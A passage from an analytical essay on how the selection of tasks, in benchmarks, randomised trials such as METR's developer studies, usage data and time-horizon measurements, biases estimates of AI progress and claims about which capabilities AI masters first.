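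Training on similar puzzles is a more serious alternative explanation. In a test on an earlier version, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC-AGI's number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC-AGI material. Burnham also thinks developers optimised for the series to some extent. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. This makes memorisation unlikely, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style. The model would then improve more at ARC-AGI-3 than at unfamiliar tasks in general.

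Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. After GPT-6 Astra's result, the foundation said the model was meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

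### What a percentage point measures

Even without filtering, the shape of a progress curve depends on which tasks the builder included. Most benchmarks contain a mix of tasks, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. Equal gains in score can reflect different gains in ability. On a test of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more correct answers, and those 60 problems may be so similar that a single new skill solves them all.

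Suppose tasks come in five levels of difficulty, and AI masters one more level each year. The table shows its scores on three tests. The first has 20 tasks at each level. The second has 80 tasks at level 3 and five at each of the others. The third is the first test without the tasks that AI could do in year 2.

| Year | Evenly spread | Mostly level 3 | Filtered in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
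| 2 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AI improves in the same way in all three columns, but the first test shows steady progress, the second shows a sudden breakthrough followed by stagnation, and the third shows two years of failure followed by rapid gains. A forecast that extended any of these curves would partly reflect the test builder's choice of tasks.

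Combining many benchmarks may not solve the problem. If most builders choose tasks just beyond what current models can do, their benchmarks will have similar gaps, and twenty similar curves may provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones.

Scores can still rank models, because a ranking requires only that better models score higher, not that every point be worth the same. In all three columns, a later model does at least as well as an earlier one. Scores can also show how many months one developer takes to match another's result on the same test. Rankings become less reliable when models have different strengths, since the mix of tasks can then decide which comes first. Phang and colleagues found that heavy filtering makes this problem worse.

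Some measurements have more natural units, such as the number of moves in ARC-AGI-3. Using half as many moves means the same thing whatever other games are in the benchmark. At its highest reasoning setting on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the typical successful player. That is easier to interpret than its 98.6% score on the same test, which is calculated by squaring, capping and weighting the results.

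## Tasks that people will not hand to an experiment

Participants in an AI experiment may withhold the tasks they most want AI to help with. The experiment then measures AI's effect only on the remaining tasks, which makes AI look less useful than it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it repeated a well-known trial of AI in programming.

### The trial of 2025

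Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers for the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) and had worked on their project for five years on average.

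Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

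This result is now dated because it describes the tools of early 2025, and it covers only developers who knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might already speed up work on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up these same developers.

Becker and colleagues asked developers to split up any task longer than two hours, and one developer said the tasks came "from the small end" of normal work. Short, well-defined tasks are easier for both experts and AI, so it is unclear which way this biased the result. One participant later wrote online that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

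### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

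Both later intervals include zero, so the numbers alone don't establish that AI saved any time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

When METR (2026) surveyed the developers, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part in the trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

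Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss required them to work without AI. This hardly mattered in the first trial, where developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. In the second, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals. But pay and AI changed at the same time, so we can't use the rise in refusals to measure how much more useful AI had become.

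Measuring the time was a separate problem. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### How withheld tasks change the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six. The average saving is:

(4 × 50% + 6 × 5%) / 10 = 23%

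If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 5%. The coin toss makes the comparison fair for the six submitted tasks, but it provides no information about the other four.

If all tasks are the same length, the trial understates the saving by the share of tasks withheld times the difference in savings between withheld and submitted tasks. Here that is 0.4 × 45, or 18 percentage points.

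The error is smaller if only some developers withhold tasks. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld those four tasks and the rest submitted all ten, the trial would find a saving of about 18%, not far from the true 23%.

The error can be larger when tasks differ in length. Cutting one task from 20 hours to 2 saves 18 hours, as much as a 5% saving on 360 hours of other work. A trial that leaves out a few such tasks could miss most of the time that AI saves.

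METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but in 2025 they were wrong even about whether it sped them up on average. If their guesses about individual tasks were no better than chance, withholding tasks would not bias the result.

A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on a web forum, suggests that developers' guesses about how much time AI would save them are somewhat informative. It estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If the first group made up half of all tasks and developers withheld all of it, the estimate would fall by only 3.5 points. But the tasks that developers refused to submit may have offered bigger savings than any in the data.

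People may also refuse to work without AI because it makes work more pleasant. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down, and some said working with it took less effort. I therefore read the refusals as good evidence that developers had come to value AI, but weaker evidence that it saved them time.

### What each remedy loses

If researchers give everyone the same task, nobody can withhold it, but the researchers then have to choose the task, which brings back the problems of benchmarks. Becker and colleagues had criticised an earlier study of this kind, in which AI made developers 56% faster. Its task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably similar to many examples in the model's training data. A fixed task also tends to exclude developers' knowledge of their own projects.

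METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that used a fixed task but let everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

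Nobody had to give up AI for this pilot, which removes the main reason to refuse. However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the speed-up on one program may not apply to other research.

Another option is to randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This gives people less reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part, since they might have to do all their work without AI. The results would also be less precise. If developers' average task times had a standard deviation of 50%, comparing 28 developers with 29 others would give a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, however many tasks each completed.

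Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they would miss long projects, and their cost would rise as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that took one developer 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it would cost $300 in the AI group and $3,000 in the other.

Researchers can also observe people's normal work without asking anyone to give up anything. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output rose less, partly because people spent longer reviewing code that AI agents had helped write. But without random assignment, it is hard to rule out that firms adopted AI just when their work was changing for other reasons.

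It is also hard to convert what researchers observe into an overall benefit. In a model of researchers' work, METR (2026) uses the formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times more productive a researcher becomes overall, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and became ten times faster, productivity would rise 2.3-fold with σ = 0.5 but 5.5-fold with σ = 2. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tests a range.

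Observation inside a company may also produce evidence that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Surveys are cheaper than any of these experiments. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. They also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of developers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the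 survey is subject to selection too.

### When people bring their own tasks to AI

Records of how people use AI have the opposite bias, because people use it for tasks where they expect it to help. In the example with ten tasks, a developer might use AI only for the four on which it saves 50%. The usage data would then show a saving of 50%, while the trial would show 5% for the same developer and the same AI.

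The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from its Claude.ai website and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. On Claude.ai, the estimated speed-up was 9-fold for requests that required a high-school education to understand and 12-fold for those that required a degree. The data came from November 2025, during METR's second trial, which found time savings of 4% and 18%.

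The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person, whereas METR's developers reported the time they actually spent. The two studies also cover different people and different kinds of work.

Anthropic also compared its data with METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 2 hours on METR's fixed tasks, 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. In Anthropic's data, Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that its users bring tasks they are more confident will work. Users can also divide a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, which is a real advantage of working with a person.

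Success rates in usage data can also rise without any change in the model. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and get successful responses more often. It attributes this to better habits and strategies. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks to avoid, and people who kept getting poor results may have stopped using Claude.

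The mix of tasks in usage data doesn't match the mix in the economy either. The full January report (Anthropic, 2026) puts computing and mathematics at 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API use, far above that job family's share of American employment. Reweighting by employment could correct this imbalance, but it wouldn't correct for how people choose which programming tasks to bring to Claude.

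The tasks that people don't bring to AI are also hard to interpret. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists may use AI less for other activities because AI does them badly, because they happen away from a computer, or because nobody has thought to try it.

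Even a complete list of the work people do with AI would exaggerate the benefit, because AI changes what they choose to do. METR (2026) describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. After AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer still splits the day equally but makes four code changes a day instead of 0.8.

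The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a 1.67-fold speed-up. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a threefold speed-up. Under METR's assumptions about how the two kinds of work combine, the engineer's output is worth 2.24 times as much as before. A researcher relying on usage data would infer the threefold gain, but some of the extra code changes were not worth making when each took five hours.

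Researchers could use trials and usage data to correct each other if they knew how much work each covered. In the example with ten tasks, researchers who knew that the developer withholds four could combine 5% and 50% into the true 23%. Usage data can't supply that share because they don't include work that people do without AI. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first findings from a survey meant to help. A trial could give a better estimate of the share if developers logged every task, and how long they expected it to take with and without AI, before deciding whether to submit it.

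## Time horizons and whether trends in software hold in other domains

A score of 70% means little outside its own benchmark, so researchers can't easily combine scores from different tests into one long trend. METR instead uses the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person and so puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. The resulting graph is among the most cited evidence on how fast AI is improving, but nearly all the tasks behind it involve software. Anyone who uses the graph to predict AI's progress in law or nursing has to assume that those fields follow a similar trend.

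### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets:

- 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script.
- 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, such as finding a bug in the input files of a simulation.
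- Seven research problems in machine learning that take eight hours each.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, so it requires no knowledge of a particular project, and a computer scores the result.

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

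ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here p is the system's chance of success and h is its time horizon. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. With that slope, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

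METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time that AI can work by itself. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. At the horizon, AI succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depended on which two-hour tasks METR had included.

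A model's time horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be between 7 and 24 minutes if based on the maintainers' times.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

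From GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, the horizon grew from two seconds to about 110 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows below come from that update. The last two come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

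| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Changing the task suite changed the measured time horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year, compared with 4.6-fold at the old one.

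METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also had no sampling frame, so neither doubling time is correct for software work in general. Kwa and colleagues found an even bigger difference between two sets of software tasks. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on their own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for the easier tasks, which would make older models look worse and growth look faster.

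Estimates also become less precise as models approach the limit of the suite. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate on five tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. At a slope of 0.6, an error of that size changes the horizon roughly threefold. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

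*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of 2025's leading models. The tasks' topics are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also have a kind of reporting bias, because they leave out failed attempts, many of which had irrelevant causes. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. But when someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

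Such errors matter less for the trend, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The newest models' horizons would then be too low compared with the older ones', and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

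Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time looks steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore had to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

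### Nine benchmarks in other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks, to see whether the trend was peculiar to its own tasks. The results describe the models of that time:

| Kind of task | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
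| Driving (Tesla's system, measured differently) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

The computer tasks were simple. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, Epoch AI reported that people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%. OSWorld's developers had found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of failed examples. These clicks may not explain the whole gap, because AI also did badly on WebArena, where it could read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

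Time horizons for physical tasks can lag just as far behind. In a January note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its horizon for software was about two hours.

METR warned that each of these estimates is noisy. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, it had to assume a slope of 0.6. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark where every task takes people two minutes, a slope of 0.6 implies a horizon of 10 minutes, but a slope of 0.3 implies 49 minutes.

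METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it could include only benchmarks with some estimate of human times and published scores for many leading models, which rules out fields that few developers care about. It also excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if human time barely predicted AI's success. That rule is sensible, because a time horizon is meaningless in such a field, but it removed the video benchmarks, where models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. The finding of exponential growth therefore applies only to well-tested fields where longer tasks are harder for AI.

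METR suggested that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If half of all fields were improving quickly and half slowly, but people built nine benchmarks in the fast fields and one in the slow fields, the results would look much like METR's, where only driving showed slow progress. METR's own tasks may have this bias, since Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two.

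The nine benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR adds that when AI can automate a whole job or field probably depends on the last skills it learns. Those skills are the least likely to have a benchmark already.

### How long a gap would last

If time horizons grow exponentially in both fields, a 50-fold gap puts the lagging field about 5.6 doublings behind (log2 50). At one doubling every four months, it would reach the leading field's present horizon in about 23 months, a shorter lag than a 50-fold gap suggests. METR similarly put computer use about two years behind mathematics and software.

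By then the leading field would have advanced further, so the lagging field must grow faster to close the gap. If the lagging field doubles every three months and the leading one every four, the lagging field gains one doubling a year and catches up in 5.6 years.

The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap, and it is less certain. A gap of 5.6 doublings takes 11 months to close if the time horizon doubles every two months, and 34 months if it doubles every six. At the rate METR measured for driving, it takes more than nine years.

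METR could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because it had data on so few of them. Its estimate for computer use dates from March 2025. At the four-month doubling time, the computer-use horizon should reach the software horizons of that date by early 2027. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still found AI agents poor at operating design software, though it did not measure a time horizon.

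### Scholl's objection

Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that the time a task takes a human can measure difficulty across different kinds of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. Scholl thinks it makes no sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

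His other main objection is that benchmarks marked by computer leave out many important problems. A computer can mark a task only if someone has specified what counts as success, and for these problems nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. Scholl expects problems with known criteria to be easier on average, because their solutions tend to be closer to existing knowledge. Like Wei, he also expects AI to be unusually good at them, because developers can train on the same criteria. If he is right, benchmarks in general overstate what AI can do.

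Scholl allowed for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. AI has since solved several of those, which fits his expectation that AI does best where a computer can recognise a solution.

Kwa and colleagues had already tried to measure some of the differences between their tasks and real work. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, limits the available resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. On the main set of tasks, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra factor. However, models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

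If that pattern holds more widely, benchmark bias makes horizons too long at any date but does not change how fast they grow. The tasks were not messy enough to settle this. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The penalty of eight percentage points per point of messiness can't stay constant up to those scores, because going from 3.2 to 12 would subtract about 70 percentage points, more than many models' entire success rate.

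METR's later work supports Scholl on the level of AI's abilities. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

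These failures don't show how fast AI is improving at judgement. Measuring that would require comparable results from earlier models, and even those might not help with the evaluation task. The score stays at zero as long as no model produces anything useful, even if the designs are getting better.

A commenter under Scholl's post defended the trend by comparing it with the scaling laws that relate a language model's computing power to its errors. Those laws made useful predictions without a theory of intelligence. The comparison supports extending the software trend for a few more doublings, but it gives less support for applying it to management, where nobody has measured a trend.

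### Time horizons inside AI companies

Companies can now compare benchmark results with their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. With a slope of 0.6, this implies a time horizon of a little under two and a half hours. Six months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, though it is a different company's model.

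Performance was uneven even within AI research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks in inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task were equally long, the same slope would give a horizon about 16 times as long for the checks as for the programming tasks. A horizon for "AI research" would then depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

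*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, Naam estimates that METR's method would give a length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmark builders' preference for clear-cut tasks.

Some of it may be due to real requests that nobody could fulfil as stated, an objection that Naam himself discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that would cut its 80% horizon to about a fifth without any change in its abilities.

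Even a fivefold correction would only reduce the 33-fold gap to about 6.6-fold. But the METR horizons in this comparison are extrapolations, which Naam inferred from a general index of benchmark scores. That index put the September frontier at 26.7 hours for 80% success, well above the range in which METR considered its earlier suite reliable.

### Whether abilities rise together

Using a general index in this way assumes that AI's abilities rise together. This assumption is also the best reply to the argument that task selection distorts the picture of AI. If models that improve at mathematics also improve at law and planning, even a badly skewed set of benchmarks will track progress in all three, much as exam results in a few school subjects predict results in others.

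The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure, gives each model a single capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and the model's expected score is:

1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit the known scores. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but the difficulties come from AI results, so nobody has to time people on the tasks. Models also don't all need to take the same tests. If an old model and an intermediate one share one benchmark, and the intermediate model and a new one share another, the index can compare the old model with the new one.

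METR used this index to assess AI progress at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

A single number can summarise many benchmarks well only if their scores share a common factor, meaning that a model's position on one largely predicts its position on the others. Epoch AI has found high correlations between benchmarks, even across fields. Kwa and colleagues found that models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. This is weaker evidence of a common factor, because almost all the tasks come from software and the correlation is partly due to the shortest tasks being easy for every model.

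Scores in different fields can also be correlated without any general ability, if companies work on each field separately but improve them all with every new model. If this shared rise over time accounts for four times as much of the variance in law and chemistry scores as everything else does, their correlation will be 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The correlation among models released at the same time could still be zero.

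The choice of benchmarks can also make one ability look general. Suppose AI has two unrelated abilities, solving checkable problems and exercising judgement, and each benchmark measures one of them perfectly. If 36 of 40 benchmarks measure the first ability, a single factor will explain 90% of the variation in scores. With 20 benchmarks for each ability, no single factor could explain more than half, so the 90% would be a result of which benchmarks people chose.

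If one general ability starts improving faster, the speed-up should appear in every field, so comparing fields is a partial test of whether trends in software hold elsewhere. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change on WeirdML V2 because it had only about a year of earlier data. It also says that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

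If the index overrepresents checkable tasks, METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic applies mainly to those tasks. "Twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents an equal gain in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has such a scale, because each measures something related to capability, which can make the real gains look larger or smaller than they are.

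Selection probably doesn't explain all of the common factor, since some of the gains of OpenAI's general models carried over to coarse robot tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx despite being poor at software engineering, which suggests that the factor has clear limits.

Researchers could test how far the common factor depends on the choice of benchmarks by drawing fields at random from a list of all work and having experts mark AI's attempts at tasks from each. The models should come from the same few months, so that their release dates can't create the correlation. If the index predicted results in these fields as well as it does on existing benchmarks, it would be a good guide to work that nobody has tested. If its predictions failed mainly on tasks that need judgement or contact with people, it would be measuring progress on the kinds of task that people tend to turn into benchmarks.

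## Do claims about the order of AI capabilities survive correction?

Safety plans often assume that AI will master one kind of work before another. Governments might prepare for automated science before capable robots. Forecasters watch coding for early warning that AI is about to take over AI research. AI companies hope that AI will help with safety research, but that help is useful only if it comes soon enough.

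The evidence for all three orders is selected, but selection can reverse an order only if its strength differs enough between the kinds of task. Suppose the record shows AI succeeding at 60% of one kind of task and 30% of another. The odds of success are then 3.5 times as high for the first kind, so the true order is reversed only if selection favours successes over failures more than 3.5 times as strongly for the first kind as for the second.

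### Scientific work before physical work

According to Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, people who believe that reasoning is easy for AI tell policymakers to prepare for mass losses of office jobs, and support investing in AI science at the expense of human scientists. People who believe that robotics is hard say there is no need to worry yet about its effects on jobs and safety. The order also matters for dangerous work, because if AI can design a pathogen years before a robot can make one, controls on laboratories and their suppliers might still prevent anyone from making it.

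The best-supported claim about the order of capabilities is that AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and software than robots have at housework. The choice of which tasks to attempt, grade and train on exaggerates this lead. Selective reporting exaggerates progress in both areas, since robot makers also publicise their best attempts, and it is unclear which area it exaggerates more.

Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two hours for software and two minutes for making coffee, a 60-fold gap. If the log-odds of success fall by the usual 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the model's odds of success on tasks of equal length would be about 35 times higher in software. To reverse the order, bias would have to inflate that ratio by a factor of roughly 35 or more. Unreported failures can't account for much of that, because METR counts failures in its software tests.

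The choice of software tasks could explain more of software's lead. Naam estimates that METR's method gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal work does. Dividing the two-hour software horizon by 33 leaves 3.6 minutes, close to the two minutes for coffee. If impossible requests account for a factor of five in Naam's gap, the corrected horizon is about 18 minutes. Software stays ahead either way, but its lead could be between twofold and ninefold instead of 60-fold. The correction is crude because it comes from other models and a different success rate.

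Knowing which of two broad categories is harder for AI also helps little in comparing particular tasks. Suppose physical tasks are on average one standard deviation harder than abstract ones, with the same spread in both groups. If we randomly picked one task from each group, the physical task would still be easier 24% of the time. By early 2026 a robot was folding towels for commercial clients, while in November the best models still failed every task Epoch AI had drawn from its own research. If the paradox is taken to predict that AI would automate scientific research before folding laundry, the prediction was wrong for uniform towels but may still prove right for a basket of mixed clothes.

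The evidence as of late 2026 supports the narrower claim that AI can do much of mathematics and software before it can do the varied physical work of a plumber or a cook. It does not show that AI will do all of a scientist's job before it does all of a warehouse picker's.

### Coding before the rest of AI research

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then the rest of AI research, after which progress becomes extremely fast. If this order is right, governments and companies can watch for coding ability as a warning and tighten their safeguards before AI starts to direct its own development.

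The key milestone is the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines as a system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The tasks include carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or choosing between them. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first such system to have at least the judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it.

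One of their two methods starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that a computer can score, and adds up the further progress needed to reach the milestone. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the pace of 2024, along with those of two professional forecasters:

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
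| Large, complicated code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
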